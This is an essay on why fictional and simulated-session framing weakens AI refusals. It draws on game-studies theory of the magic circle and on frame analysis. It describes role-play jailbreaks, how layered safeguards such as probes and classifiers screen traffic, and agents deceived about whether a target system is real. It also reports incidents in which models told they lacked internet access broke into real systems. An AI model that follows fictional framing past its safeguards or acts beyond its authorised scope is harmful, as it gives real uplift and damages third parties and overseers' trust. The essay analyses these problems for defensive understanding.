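# Fictional framing, the magic circle and why role-play weakens AI refusals

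## Refusals, role-play and simulated sessions

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to hold a conversation, follow instructions and decline some requests. Declining a request because the answer or action would be harmful is called a *refusal*. A model that refuses a plain request will sometimes grant it when it is part of a story, game or role-play (*fictional framing*), or when someone tells the model that it is in a test, exercise or simulation where its actions affect nothing real (*simulated-session framing*). *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) describes models that comply with a harmful request inside a role-play even though the request is still stated in plain words.

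People handle this kind of pretence all the time, mostly without trouble. Game scholars use the term "magic circle" for the boundary players agree on, inside which the rules and meanings of the game replace ordinary ones. Before considering how far that idea applies to a machine, it helps to know how a model learns to refuse, because the method already suggests where stories might cause difficulty.

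### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. At this stage, the model can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a burglar's monologue, and it has no settled tendency to refuse any of them. Further training, called post-training, then turns it into an assistant.

The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse too much, gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a single request and its sample answer it comes to this:

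$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

Here *q* is the request, the *a*'s are the *n* tokens of the answer in order, and *P* is the probability the model currently gives each token after reading the request and the tokens before it. Training lowers the average of *L* over the whole training set, which makes the sample answers more likely. The model learns to refuse only through the data, in which developers mix ordinary requests and their answers with harmful requests and polite refusals. Few refusals are needed. The paper cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, in which refusals made up roughly 5% of the examples and the model then responded safely to roughly 95% of harmful prompts.

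This method takes few resources, but one might worry about it because no term in the formula represents harm or the people who might be harmed. The model learns which kinds of requests were refused in the training set and has to extend that pattern to requests that weren't in it. It has no clear basis for deciding whether to refuse a burglar's speech in a novel unless the examples include a few similar requests.

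*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares plain imitation with two more elaborate ways to train refusals. In the first, the model imitates answers that begin with explicit reasoning about whether the request is safe. The second, odds ratio preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same request and trains the model to favour the better one. The researchers fine-tuned the base versions of three open models, each with eight or nine billion parameters, with each of the three methods to learn whether the internal mechanism of refusal depends on the training method or on the model's design. "Refusal training" therefore covers several procedures, which may not all change the model in the same way.

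What the examples teach depends on what the developer wants, and some developers publish that, as OpenAI (2025) does in a long document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document contains a few hard rules, which no user can override, and a larger number of defaults, which users can. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking for a roasting, but cannot override the hard rule against helping with a bomb. In fiction, a character's rudeness or menace is covered by the defaults, so a novelist may have as much of it as the book needs. The ban on detailed, actionable steps for illicit or dangerous activities is a hard rule, with no exception for context.

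Writing a rule in the Spec doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Two of the reasons OpenAI gives for its models falling short of the Spec are directly relevant to stories. Training can't cover every situation that arises in real use, and a model can give the right outputs in training for reasons its developers did not intend, then fail in a new situation.

Older refusal training also has difficulty with fiction because it relied on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that developers traditionally taught models to comply in full if the intent looked fine and refuse outright if it looked bad. This works well for openly malicious requests but badly when the intent is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a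 firework display. The user may be planning a holiday show, doing a school project, or building explosives. Fiction obscures intent even more, usually innocently, because the writer intends to produce a novel, while the intent to commit a burglary, for example, belongs to a character.

### Classifiers and monitors

Trained refusal is one of several safeguards. A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop harmful output or action, including written rules, limits on who may use a model, and programs that monitor the model from outside. Developers combine safeguards because each has weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report, describes the usual combination as a model trained to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and tracking after release. According to the second update of the International AI Safety Report (2025),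 three leading developers released new models with enhanced safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a stack in fairly concrete terms. (A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before release. The two names refer to one model with stricter and looser safeguards.) To catch harmful cybersecurity requests, a small program called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Flagged conversations go to a classifier, a separate language model whose output is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. If it is blocked, an older, less capable model takes over on most interfaces. Anthropic also runs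 offline monitoring, which examines conversations afterwards.

These outer layers are strongest in areas where the developer expects catastrophic harm, such as biology and cybersecurity. A story about a burglary would presumably get past them, so whether it is refused would depend entirely on the model's own judgement.

### The locksmith's speech

Suppose a crime novelist asks a chat model to write a speech for an old locksmith who has become a thief. He sits in a stranger's kitchen at night and explains to the homeowner how little protection the front door ever gave.

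The model can write a menacing speech for the locksmith without teaching the reader anything about locks. "You bought the expensive one," he says. "I was sorry to see that. I'd been looking forward to the practice." This shows that he is skilled, patient and a little vain. The model can also write a speech in which he correctly describes his tools, the order in which he uses them and what his fingers feel for at each step. Both speeches are fiction, but a reader could use the second to open a real door.

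*Uplift* is the real help towards causing harm that a text gives beyond what its reader could already get. A speech about picking locks gives little uplift because hobbyists openly teach the craft, and many people would let the novelist have the longer version. Hardly anyone would allow a similarly detailed speech about a nerve agent.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives a similar example without fiction. The model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, without detailed instructions for carrying them out. OpenAI accepts the risk that a thief could misuse the shopkeeper's answer, because withholding all knowledge that could be misused would be impractical. A change of framing can therefore justify a different answer, but changing the answer is a problem when the harm stays the same.

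### Writing a story, playing a character, acting in a session

The novelist wants a piece of writing, and the model acts as an author. A harmful result here is a text that helps someone do harm, and the text gives the same help to the novelist as to someone who reads it years later.

Now suppose the user wants to talk to the locksmith instead of reading a speech by him, and asks the model to play the part. The model takes on a *persona*, a character that it presents in place of its default persona of a helpful assistant. Usable instructions can still slip out, but the conversation can also harm the user, because the locksmith's threats are now addressed to a real person. A user may enjoy a frightening scene, but the same lines can harm someone who is fourteen, or who has stopped playing and is really afraid. In its announcement of protections for teenagers, OpenAI lists romantic or sexualised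 role-play among the areas where its models should take extra care, alongside self-harm and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour.

Harm of this kind tends to build up over many turns, so single answers are a poor guide to it. In Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the model gave harmless responses to 99.28% of single messages that posed a potential risk of suicide or self-harm. In whole conversations on the subject, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 69%, plus or minus nine points. (The figure was 90% in Anthropic's consumer app, where every conversation includes standing instructions to the model.) The two tests were graded differently, so their results are not directly comparable, and neither tested role-play. But long role-play has the same problem, because it is also a long conversation.

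The remaining situation involves an *agent*, a model that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or using websites. Suppose a security firm asks an agent to test an office building's electronic locks and says the control system on the network is a replica. If it is, the agent can unlock every door without harming anyone. But if someone has typed in the wrong address, the agent will unlock a real building in the middle of the night. The harm here comes from an action on a real system, and it may involve no objectionable text. OpenAI's list of side effects that an agent should minimize consists of ordinary actions: spending money, sending emails, deleting files and passing on private data.

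The agent's case also differs from the novelist's because the firm's claim that the control system is a replica can be mistaken or a lie. The novelist can't really be wrong that the locksmith is invented, since inventing him is all it takes to make that true. If the control system is real, no agreement between the firm and the agent will make it a replica. The agent therefore needs evidence about where it is and a clear *scope*, meaning the systems and people its task authorises it to affect and the actions it may take.

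### Why models cannot simply refuse to pretend

Developers could try to solve this problem by training models to refuse any request on a dangerous subject that is framed as a story or simulation, but this would block many valuable uses. Crime novels need criminals who sound competent. Banks train staff with mock calls from fraudsters. Someone who dreads confronting an abusive parent may want to rehearse the conversation first, and the rehearsal is of little use if the model plays the parent as kind.

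Security work relies even more on pretence. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard form of test, the participant gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. Anthropic routinely runs these exercises on its models before release. In 2026 it searched for cases where a model might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test, and the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts.

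Developers also use role-play to test whether their models are safe, and a model that refused all pretence involving harm could not help test its successors. For the long conversations in Anthropic's tests, staff describe an imaginary user's persona, objectives and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user in a conversation with the model being tested. In another test, a model plays a human attacker and gets up to 400 calls to the system it is trying to break.

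Blocking too much does harm even where the danger is most serious. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85%, which the company expected to help with everyday matters such as lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. The same trade-off appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's test results. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of clearly harmful single requests and refused none of the benign ones. With the consumer app's instructions, the first figure rose to 99.53%, and wrongful refusals rose to 0.34%. That trade-off is worthwhile, but both rates rose in every model that Anthropic tested with and without the instructions, and a rule against dangerous fiction would raise them much more.

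A rule against fictional framing would not close the gap either. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as a violent extremist when the request was framed as an academic or historical exercise. If stories were forbidden, people could still cite scholarship, journalism or a shopkeeper's worry about theft, all of which are also honest reasons to ask.

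### The two questions

If models must continue to role-play, it matters why role-play weakens their refusals. In several areas of testing, Anthropic's reviewers found that Claude Opus 5's failures clustered in requests framed as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, and found that a model's internal states at the request itself still differed between the two, even where role-play had turned a refusal into an answer. This gives reason to doubt that fictional framing works by stopping the model from recognizing the request as harmful. Something goes wrong between recognizing the harm and acting on it, and the first task is to explain what.

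The other question is whether developers can get models to track where the fiction ends. For the novelist, it ends when the locksmith's dialogue becomes a working procedure. In the conversation, it ends when the user's fear is no longer part of the game, which may happen without anyone saying so. For the agent, it ends when its actions affect real systems, however the instructions describe them. OpenAI's rule for agents is that a model should act as if its side effects were real, even when it is probably in a simulation, "unless explicitly instructed otherwise". The exception is reasonable because testers need it, but it means the agent has to trust whoever gives the instructions. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models were told that they had no internet access, and they broke into real systems.

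## The magic circle and the dispute about it

The user in a role-play and the agent in a supposed simulation both rely on a boundary between pretence and ordinary life. Game scholars call such a boundary the magic circle and have argued about it for decades. The debate began with the strong claim that ordinary rules stop at the edge of the game and ended with a much weaker, more plausible one.

### Huizinga's playgrounds

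The idea goes back to the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga. In *Homo Ludens*, first published in Dutch in 1938, Huizinga (1949) argues that play is older than culture and runs through law, war, ritual and poetry. He describes play as first of all free. A person who plays under orders is at best imitating play, and an adult can put a game off or stop it at any time.

Play is also a step out of ordinary life, and players know they are pretending even when they take the pretence seriously. Huizinga tells of a four-year-old who sat at the front of a row of chairs, pretending to be a train. When his father hugged him, the boy asked him not to kiss the engine, because then the carriages wouldn't think it was real.

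Play is limited in time and place. A game begins and ends, and it happens in a space that the players have marked off, either physically or only in their minds. The rules are absolute within that space. If somebody breaks them, the game collapses, and the umpire's whistle returns the players to ordinary life.

Huizinga includes the "magic circle" in a list of play-grounds, along with the arena, the card table, the temple, the stage, the screen, the tennis court and the court of justice. The circle is presumably the one a magician draws before starting work, and Huizinga gives it no special importance. Stenros, in *In Defence of a Magic Circle* (2012), counts only six appearances of the phrase in the English translation.

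One of the six comes close to the modern use. Huizinga compares the cheat, who pretends to play and so outwardly still respects the magic circle, with the spoil-sport, who ignores the rules or walks off. (People forgive the cheat more easily, he thinks, because the spoil-sport shows everyone how flimsy their shared world was.)

Huizinga claims that the laws and customs of ordinary life no longer count inside the circle, and he places play as such outside vice and virtue. This is hard to accept as it stands. His examples include initiation feasts during which a whole tribe suspends its feuds. This weakens his claim a little, since a truce forbids killings that custom would otherwise allow or even demand, so the special rules are stricter than the ordinary ones. He also says that players prove their fairness by keeping to the rules when they badly want to win, which sounds very much like a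 moral judgement about conduct inside the game. And he thought the mood of play unstable, because ordinary life can return at any moment through an interruption from outside, a broken rule, or a player falling out of the mood.

### Caillois on stakes and pretending

The French sociologist Roger Caillois kept most of this and repaired a hole in it. Huizinga had said that nobody can profit from play, which leaves out casinos, lotteries and betting on horses. Caillois, in *The Structure and Classification of Games* (1955), objected that gambling has an important place in the daily life of many peoples. At that point he listed three traits of play: it is free, separate and regulated. His book *Man, Play, and Games* followed in 1958 and has six:

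- free: if someone forces a player to take part, the activity stops being play;
- separate: it keeps to limits of time and space that the players know beforehand;
- uncertain: nobody can tell the course or the result in advance;
- unproductive: it creates no goods or wealth, though property may pass from one player to another;
- regulated: conventions suspend the ordinary rules and put others in their place for a while;
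- make-believe: the players are aware that what they are doing is unreal compared with ordinary life.

The fourth feature lets the gamblers back in, because poker moves money around the table and creates none.

Caillois also thought that an activity with high stakes could still be a game. In *Unity of Play* (1957), he points out that a man can die in a tournament as well as in a war. He argues that the tournament is still a game because it has more rules, is more isolated from the rest of life and by its nature has no consequences outside the arena. The last claim is open to dispute, since a death in the arena also affects the man's family.

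Caillois cared more about who is in control. Henricks (2010), in *Caillois's Man, Play, and Games*, explains that Caillois contrasted play with the sacred on this point. Worshippers put themselves at the mercy of a greater power, whereas players set the conditions and decide how much to risk.

Caillois sorted games into contests, games of chance, games that make people dizzy, and *mimicry*, in which the player pretends to be someone else. Role-play is mimicry, and Caillois noticed that continuous obedience to precise rules is less obvious there than in other games. An actor has to keep to the script, but the script supplies the content of the part and does not regulate the activity as the fixed rules of chess do. This may be why people so often have to spell out the limits of a role-play separately.

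He also distinguished pretending from deceiving. A masked reveller at a carnival doesn't want anyone to believe that he is a real marquis, but a spy isn't playing, because he wants people to believe his disguise. Someone who tells an agent that a live control system is a replica, knowing that it isn't, is deceiving the agent like the spy, even if the instructions sound like the start of a game.

### Suits on why players accept rules

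In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as trying to bring about some state of affairs using only the means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and the players accept the rules just because they make the activity possible. For example, a golfer could easily get the ball into the hole by carrying it there, but accepts a rule against this because without such rules there would be no golf. Suits called this acceptance the *lusory attitude*, from the Latin word for a game.

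People can have the lusory attitude and other motives at once. A professional plays for money, and someone else may join a game to be near another player, but Stenros notes that on Suits's view both must still take the rules seriously for there to be a game at all. The attitude therefore doesn't depend on having fun or on a special place.

It also has a fairly narrow scope. Accepting the rules of golf gives the golfer a reason not to pick up the ball, but no reason to swing while a child is standing in front of him. Huizinga's claim about ordinary laws would have been much easier to defend if he had said that players take on some extra rules and set aside only the ordinary rules that would make the game impossible.

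### How the phrase became a term

The game designers Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman gave "magic circle" its present meaning in their textbook *Rules of Play* (2003). In *This Is Not a Game*, a selection from the book, they acknowledge that the magic circle is only one example in Huizinga's list, and they adopt the term as shorthand for the special place in time and space that a game creates.

Salen and Zimmerman illustrate the magic circle with a backgammon set on a coffee table. As a decoration, the set can have pieces missing or out of place. Once two friends sit down to play, the position of every piece matters, and the players move them only as the rules allow. The "magic" is this change of meaning. Salen and Zimmerman also say that the circle is fragile and needs constant maintenance.

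They also wrote that the space inside the circle is "enclosed and separate from the real world". Stenros, who quotes the sentence, thinks much of the later criticism grew out of it, although the rest of their account describes a less closed space.

### Online worlds, gamblers and passers-by

Many of the critics studied online games in which thousands of people share a world for years. *There is No Magic Circle* (Consalvo, 2009) begins with a scene from one of them, *Final Fantasy XI*. A crowd at the auction house gathered around a character called Kofgood, slapped and poked him, and shouted that he was ruining the economy. They believed the player behind him was selling the game's currency for real money. Kofgood calmly finished his business and left.

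Her longer example is a program for *World of Warcraft* that runs a character along a set path, killing and looting automatically, so that its owner can skip the tedious stages. The game's developer, Blizzard, treated this as a breach of its terms of service and sued the makers. Some people used the program to raise characters for sale, and others because they had already played through the same stages several times. Among the players who didn't use it, some might hunt the automated characters down, some might buy one, and some might be glad that a machine had cleared a dangerous area for them. An observer who asks only whether somebody broke the circle gets the answer yes and learns none of this. Consalvo concludes that the ordinary rules of life do apply inside games, alongside the games' own rules and in competition with them. (She prefers to speak of frames, the sociologist Erving Goffman's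 term, between which players switch quickly.)

Her conclusion is hard to dispute, since ordinary rules govern a lawsuit. But the scene at the auction house is also evidence for a boundary. The crowd was angry because Kofgood had brought outside money into a place where they thought it didn't belong, which suggests that they recognised a line and thought he had crossed it.

The economist Edward Castronova had already suggested in 2005 that "membrane" would be a better word for the edge of an online world. Players carry their habits and attitudes through it in both directions, and swords and gold from the game sell for dollars on outside markets. He still wanted to keep the membrane, because he thought people need fantasy spaces.

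T. L. Taylor, who studied players of *EverQuest*, doubted that games are as separate from life as *Rules of Play* seemed to suggest. Consalvo reports Taylor's finding that players often didn't mention fun when explaining why they played, and that the most dedicated saw grind and hard work as part of the game. Stenros partly answers Taylor by arguing that if an online world is a place where people play and also do other things, a business deal there is no more puzzling than one on a golf course.

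Marinka Copier objected to the image of a magic circle because it suggests that players step over a line into a wonderland that was already there. In her view, players construct the space by negotiating with one another and with the game's producers. In *Beyond the Magic Circle*, she finds that role-players in *World of Warcraft* negotiate across several boundaries at once, including those between real and imaginary and between online and offline.

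Thomas Malaby was harsher, and his evidence came from fieldwork among backgammon gamblers in Greece. He argued that any game can have social and cultural consequences as well as material ones. Caillois's definition allows for money changing hands, but it is less clear how it accounts for damage to the loser's standing among his neighbours, which lasts after the game ends. Yet Stenros points out that even Malaby calls games "relatively separate" from everyday life, to a degree that depends on the culture.

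Daniel Pargman and Peter Jakobsson challenged the idea that play is magical. They interviewed and observed keen players at home and found very little magic in how they played. People played with the television on, or for a few minutes while the pasta cooked.

The hardest cases for a closed circle are *pervasive games*, which extend play into ordinary places and times, often among people who haven't joined. In Assassin, a game popular on American campuses in the 1970s and 1980s, students hunt one another with dart guns for days or weeks while going about their lives. Salen and Zimmerman describe a larger example that promoted the film *A.I.* in 2001. Its designers spread a story across many websites, none labelled as fiction. They telephoned players at home and staged rallies against robots in three American cities. Some players enjoyed not quite knowing what was real, and some were uneasy.

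Another of their examples is a live role-playing game about vampires, which ran for years in public places in New York such as Grand Central Station. A character on the run might hide in a crowd of commuters. In the story, vampires keep their existence secret from humans, so the players lowered their voices whenever a stranger came near, which also kept the game secret. But the commuters had not agreed to take part. Players could cross their arms to become invisible to the other vampires, but a security guard could still see them, and no rule of the game could give them permission to frighten a stranger.

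### Zimmerman's reply

In *Jerked Around by the Magic Circle* (2012), Zimmerman complained that the critics were attacking a view nobody holds. He took the blame for the term, writing that he and Salen had "more or less invented" the concept from pieces of Huizinga and Caillois and his earlier work with the designer Frank Lantz. But he said they had never meant that a game is sealed off from life outside it. A friendship between two chess players, for example, will affect how they play. He saw the concept as a tool for designers, who should judge it by its usefulness and may treat the circle as open or closed depending on the problem they are solving.

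Jesper Juul had made a similar defence in *The magic circle and the puzzle piece* (2008). He argued that much of the criticism rests on a misreading, because Huizinga, Salen and Zimmerman all say that the players create the circle. On his reading, Copier's point about negotiation is closer to agreeing with them than to objecting.

Zimmerman seems to be right that the strict view has no defenders. Stenros also looked for one, and the closest he found was Caillois, who blamed the corruption of play for alcoholism and drug use, among other evils. But even Caillois held that play and ordinary life *should* stay apart, not that they do.

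Zimmerman's defence, though, leaves an idea that he says is so simple as to be almost banal, and he allows that almost any physical or social space could count as a magic circle. Designers can use it as a reminder that context changes what things mean. But a boxer, a role-player or an agent in a security test needs to know which ordinary rules a particular context suspends, and the idea doesn't specify them.

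### Three boundaries instead of one

Stenros's own defence is more useful because he separates the idea into a state of mind, a social agreement and a site. The state of mind is a *psychological bubble*, in which a person feels playful and safe, whether or not they are safe. He reserves the name "magic circle" for the social agreement, which people make, openly or tacitly, when they play together. The *arena* is a place, time or product that a culture sets aside for play, such as April Fool's Day or a tennis court, which is still an arena when nobody is on it.

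The bubble, the arena and the agreement often coincide, but in many of the disputed cases they don't. The player waiting for the pasta, or grinding through a dull evening in *EverQuest*, may have no bubble but still be keeping the agreement. The crowd around Kofgood shared an arena with him but was quarrelling about the agreement. The commuter in Grand Central Station stood in the arena the vampires had borrowed but had no part in their agreement. A role-player who becomes truly afraid, as a chat model's user may, has lost the bubble while the others carry on as agreed.

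### What a working boundary needs

The magic circle survives this dispute as a boundary that people negotiate, that lets things through in both directions, and that lasts only while they maintain it. Stenros quotes a definition from his colleague Markus Montola, in which everything people do in a game is as real as anything else they do, and their agreement gives it a special social meaning.

A boxer's punch is real, but the law accepts it in the ring when it would not in the street. Courts also leave a referee's rulings alone, as the legal scholar Greg Lastowka observed, but they still enforce contract law in sport.

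Role-players have a similar understanding about blame. One of them, Toni Sihvonen, described it as a contract not to draw conclusions about the player from what the character does. The contract doesn't change the effects of what is said. The other players learn nothing about the person playing a villain when the villain insults the hero, but if the villain reads out a real stranger's address, everyone at the table now has it.

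Such a boundary works only if everyone whose treatment it changes accepts it. Zimmerman ran a card game called Suspicion at a company of about a hundred people. He invited all of them by email, and about twenty joined. No one invited the New York commuters to the vampire game, so the players' agreement with each other could not change what they owed the commuters. Likewise, the people in the building have not accepted any agreement between the security firm and its agent.

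Participants also need to know when the game is on, how far it extends and what it permits. The organiser of the vampire game opened and closed every session by blowing imaginary pixie dust over the players, and he restricted where they could go. In the game Suspicion, meetings with outside clients were out of bounds. Salen and Zimmerman warn that a game that blends too well into its surroundings can lose the safety and trust that hold its players together.

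Players also need a way to stop that works when someone uses it. Huizinga mentions the umpire's whistle, and Caillois mentions the player who calls out "I give up". Suspicion was weak on this point because it lasted a whole working week and took place in the players' own offices, so anyone who came to work had to be ready for an attack. A worker could walk in on his boss, accuse her of being an enemy and try to take her cards, and she would still be his boss when the week was over.

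## How players signal that they are playing

The organiser of the New York vampire game opened each session with imaginary pixie dust, but most play begins without ceremony. When two children start wrestling on a lawn, both know at once that it isn't a fight, and an adult watching from a window usually knows too. As they grapple and shout, the children are somehow also telling each other that they are playing.

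### The nip and the bite

In "A Theory of Play and Fantasy" (1955), which he later included in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), the anthropologist Gregory Bateson tried to explain how players signal that they are playing. In January 1952 he had gone to the Fleishhacker Zoo in San Francisco to find out whether animals can recognise that their signals are only signals. An animal that smells a mate and becomes excited is responding automatically, but one that recognises a signal as a signal can also distrust, fake or correct it. At the zoo he saw two young monkeys playing. Their actions were similar to combat but not quite the same, and it was clear to him, and evidently to the monkeys, that they weren't fighting.

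Bateson concluded that the monkeys must be able to exchange some signal that means "this is play". He called this *metacommunication*, which is communication about the relationship between the parties, and so about how to interpret what they say. For example, someone who has said "The cat is on the mat" might add "I was being friendly when I told you where the cat was", which is about the speakers rather than the cat.

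In Bateson's analysis, a monkey's playful nip stands for a bite, and the game depends on both monkeys recognising the likeness. A real bite means something, such as an attack, but the nip does not carry that meaning, so the monkey that receives it has no reason to flee or fight back. Play therefore involves three kinds of message: real signs of a mood, imitations of those signs, and messages that let the receiver tell the two apart. Without the third kind, a monkey will respond to a nip as if it were a bite.

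Bateson thought that "this is play" is also a paradox. He pictured a frame around a group of statements, the first of which reads "All statements within this frame are untrue". That statement is itself inside the frame, so if it is true, it is untrue. Bertrand Russell's theory of logical types avoids such paradoxes by forbidding a statement to apply to itself. Bateson replied that it would be bad natural history to expect mammals to follow a logician's rules.

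The paradox is weaker than Bateson needed, as he partly admits. If even one other statement in the frame is true, the first statement is false and there is no contradiction. To avoid this problem, he appealed to unconscious thinking, which he believed cannot tell "some" from "all". That claim is hard to test, and his account of play works without it. More importantly, players usually send the message "this is play" with the same faces, bodies and voices that they are playing with, which makes the message easy to miss.

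He gives an example from the Andaman Islands, where enemies made peace by letting each side strike the other. Someone could always mistake a ritual blow for a real one, and then the ceremony became a battle. Some games are built on the question "Is this play?", such as the hazing of new members, in which the newcomers are not supposed to be sure.

Players can separate playing from talking about the game by stopping. Bateson imagines two canasta players who put down their cards, discuss the rules, and start playing again with different ones. He thought this separation was impossible in psychotherapy, because a patient or therapist can propose a change in the rules only by behaving differently, and the new behaviour is already part of the session. In role-play, someone can either halt the scene to talk about it or steer it from inside through what a character says. If they steer it from inside,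 the others may not notice that anyone has proposed a change.

### Keying and fabrication

Erving Goffman, whose frames Consalvo preferred to the magic circle, took the word *frame* from Bateson and wrote a long book about it, *Frame Analysis* (1974). He used it to mean the shared understanding of what kind of activity is going on, which people rely on whenever they know how to behave. His examples are mostly human, such as plays, swindles, rehearsals and practical jokes, but Jerolmack, Westberry and Teo (2024) say in *Frame Analysis and Animal Studies* that few readers notice how seriously he also engages with research on animals.

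The most basic frames are *primary frameworks*. Davis (1975) explains in *Review Symposium*, a review of Goffman's book, that these are either natural, for events that nobody guides, or social, for things that people do on purpose. People can transform an activity that already makes sense in a primary framework. In a *keying*, a term Goffman takes from changing key in music, they pattern a new activity on the old one, and everyone taking part understands that it is now something else. In a *fabrication*, one or more people manage the activity so that others form a false belief about what is going on.

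Suppose a locksmith picks the lock of a front door at midnight. The neighbours use a social framework to understand this, because he is doing it on purpose. If a gale had blown the door open, they would have used a natural framework and blamed the weather. The owner may have lost her keys and hired him, or he may be a burglar, but in either case he is opening the door in earnest.

If a film crew is on the pavement, the locksmith is playing a burglar, and the director, the crew and the owner who rented them the house all know it. They have keyed a burglary. They could also key it by rehearsing without cameras or by demonstrating the technique to apprentices, and a comedian could later add another layer by parodying the film.

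For an example of a fabrication, suppose that the man behind the camera is a thief. He has told the locksmith that they are making a low-budget film and that the house belongs to his aunt. The locksmith believes the burglary is keyed, but it is real. The locksmith makes the same movements with the same tools as he would for an honest director, so the thief only had to fake the message that this is a film.

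Either frame can break. While the honest crew is filming, a neighbour may mistake the scene for a real burglary and call the police. The director explains, the police leave, and filming starts again. Davis counts such errors among the usual causes of trouble in keyed frames, along with ambiguity, when someone can't tell which frame applies, and dispute, when people disagree about it. The thief's frame breaks when the real owner comes downstairs. No explanation will restore it, and the locksmith has to reinterpret the whole evening. Davis says that fabricated frames break more easily than keyed ones because they depend on one side not knowing something, and that the break does more to discredit the people who maintained them.

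An apparent break can also be part of the show. Davis mentions the playwright Pirandello, whose characters discuss their own acting, and televised wrestling, in which the contestants cheat behind the referee's back to excite the crowd. So if an actor stops and says he can't go on, the audience may reasonably wait to see whether it's in the script.

Some deception doesn't amount to fabrication. A poker player who bluffs misleads the others about her cards, but they all know that bluffing is part of poker. Harrop, Gibbs and Carter (2013), in *The Pretence Awareness Contexts and Oscillating Nature of Coaching Frames*, report that Goffman excluded such strategic deceit from fabrication for this reason. Sources disagree about theatre. Davis lists plays among the keyings, while Burgard and Schlembach (2013), in *Frames of Fraud*, treat theatre as a harmless fabrication. Davis's classification seems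 better, since an audience caught up in *King Lear* still knows it is watching a play. Not knowing how the play ends is ignorance of the frame's content, like a poker player's ignorance of her opponent's hand.

Goffman also separated *benign* fabrications from *exploitative* ones, such as confidence tricks and espionage. Surprise parties, practical jokes and psychology experiments are benign because they help the people they deceive or do them no serious harm.

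### Person, player and character

In the locksmith's case the frame stays the same for a whole evening, but at a role-playing table it changes every few seconds. In games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, each player speaks for a character, a gamemaster describes the world, and dice often settle what happens. The sociologist Gary Alan Fine heard about these games in 1977 and spent the next year or so with groups in Minneapolis, as a player and gamemaster. Copier sets out the three levels that Fine described in *Shared Fantasy* (1983).

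The first level is the *person*, who lives in the ordinary world and may be hungry or have to get up early. The second is the *player*, who knows the rules and wants to roll a high number. The third is the *character*, who lives in the fantasy and doesn't know about the dice. Each level is a separate frame, or way of understanding what is going on.

Players switch between speaking in and out of character very quickly. In an example from Harrop and colleagues, someone begins a question about an inn in mock-medieval English, breaks off to ask the others where they are, and then finishes the question in the same mock-medieval style. The words "doth" and "thy" serve as Bateson's play signal by marking which words belong to the character. Fine called this constant shifting of attention an oscillation in how engrossed people are, and found that players are very good at it.

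They find it harder to keep knowledge at the right level. Suppose a player hears the others discussing the rules for poison and traps, and guesses that they are plotting against her character. By convention, her character still has to walk into the room without suspecting anything. Fine noted that people sometimes ignore this separation, "because player, person and character share a brain". Harrop and colleagues found a similar pretence outside role-play, in three studies of video games with 49 participants. An experienced player who coaches a newcomer during a match may see information that an opponent should not have, and everyone is often expected to carry on as if he hadn't.

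Characters can also know things their players do not, as when a wizard knows how to perform a ritual. This gap makes much dangerous fiction harmless. A player who knows nothing about locks can say "I pick the lock" and roll the dice, and the character can get in without anyone at the table learning how to pick a lock. A language model that plays a locksmith may have been trained on many texts about locks, so the character's dialogue can contain real instructions.

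Daniel Mackay, whose scheme Copier also describes, later divided the levels further. He separates players who narrate in the third person ("the thief opens the door") from players who speak as the character ("I'm in"), and he puts the gamemaster's descriptions in a separate frame. In a single evening, people therefore both tell a story and act in one, and they switch between the two without announcing it.

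### Dark play

Fine's players all knew that they were in a game. In his essay "Playing" (1988), the performance theorist Richard Schechner used the term *dark play* for cases where some of the people involved don't know. For example, a man on a long train journey might invent a name, a career and a dead wife while talking to the woman opposite. She believes him, and may never find out that he was playing.

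In Goffman's terms this is a fabrication, and Copier's example of a fabrication is someone who is part of a game without knowing it. Unlike a swindler, the man on the train does it for the thrill and gets no money. It also differs from hazing, where the newcomers at least suspect that something is going on. The vampire players in Grand Central Station came close to dark play when they hid their game from the commuters, but they did so to keep the commuters out of it.

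The woman on the train has none of the protection that a game gives its players. She can't stop a game she doesn't know about, and she can't discount what the man says as a character's words. If his story moves her to talk about her own divorce, she has told a stranger something true and private.

### Bleed, and the character as an alibi

People who know they are playing can still be affected by what happens. Bateson mentions a man in a cinema who is as terrified by a spear flying out of a 3D screen as he would be by a real one. Role-players call the way feelings cross between player and character *bleed*, a term from Nordic live-action role-play, or *larp*, where players physically act out what their characters do.

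*Let the Magic Circle Bleed* (Creane, 2021) distinguishes two directions of *bleed* between player and character. In *bleed-in*, the player's own emotions affect what the character does. In *bleed-out*, emotions that arose when the character responded to something in the game stay with the player afterwards. Creane's example is the video game *Undertale*, in which players can fight their way through or refuse to kill anyone. She killed one character early on because she thought she was still in a tutorial, regretted it and started again. The game's narrator kept reminding her of it anyway, and she thought of the insects she had killed at home because she was too lazy to carry them outside.

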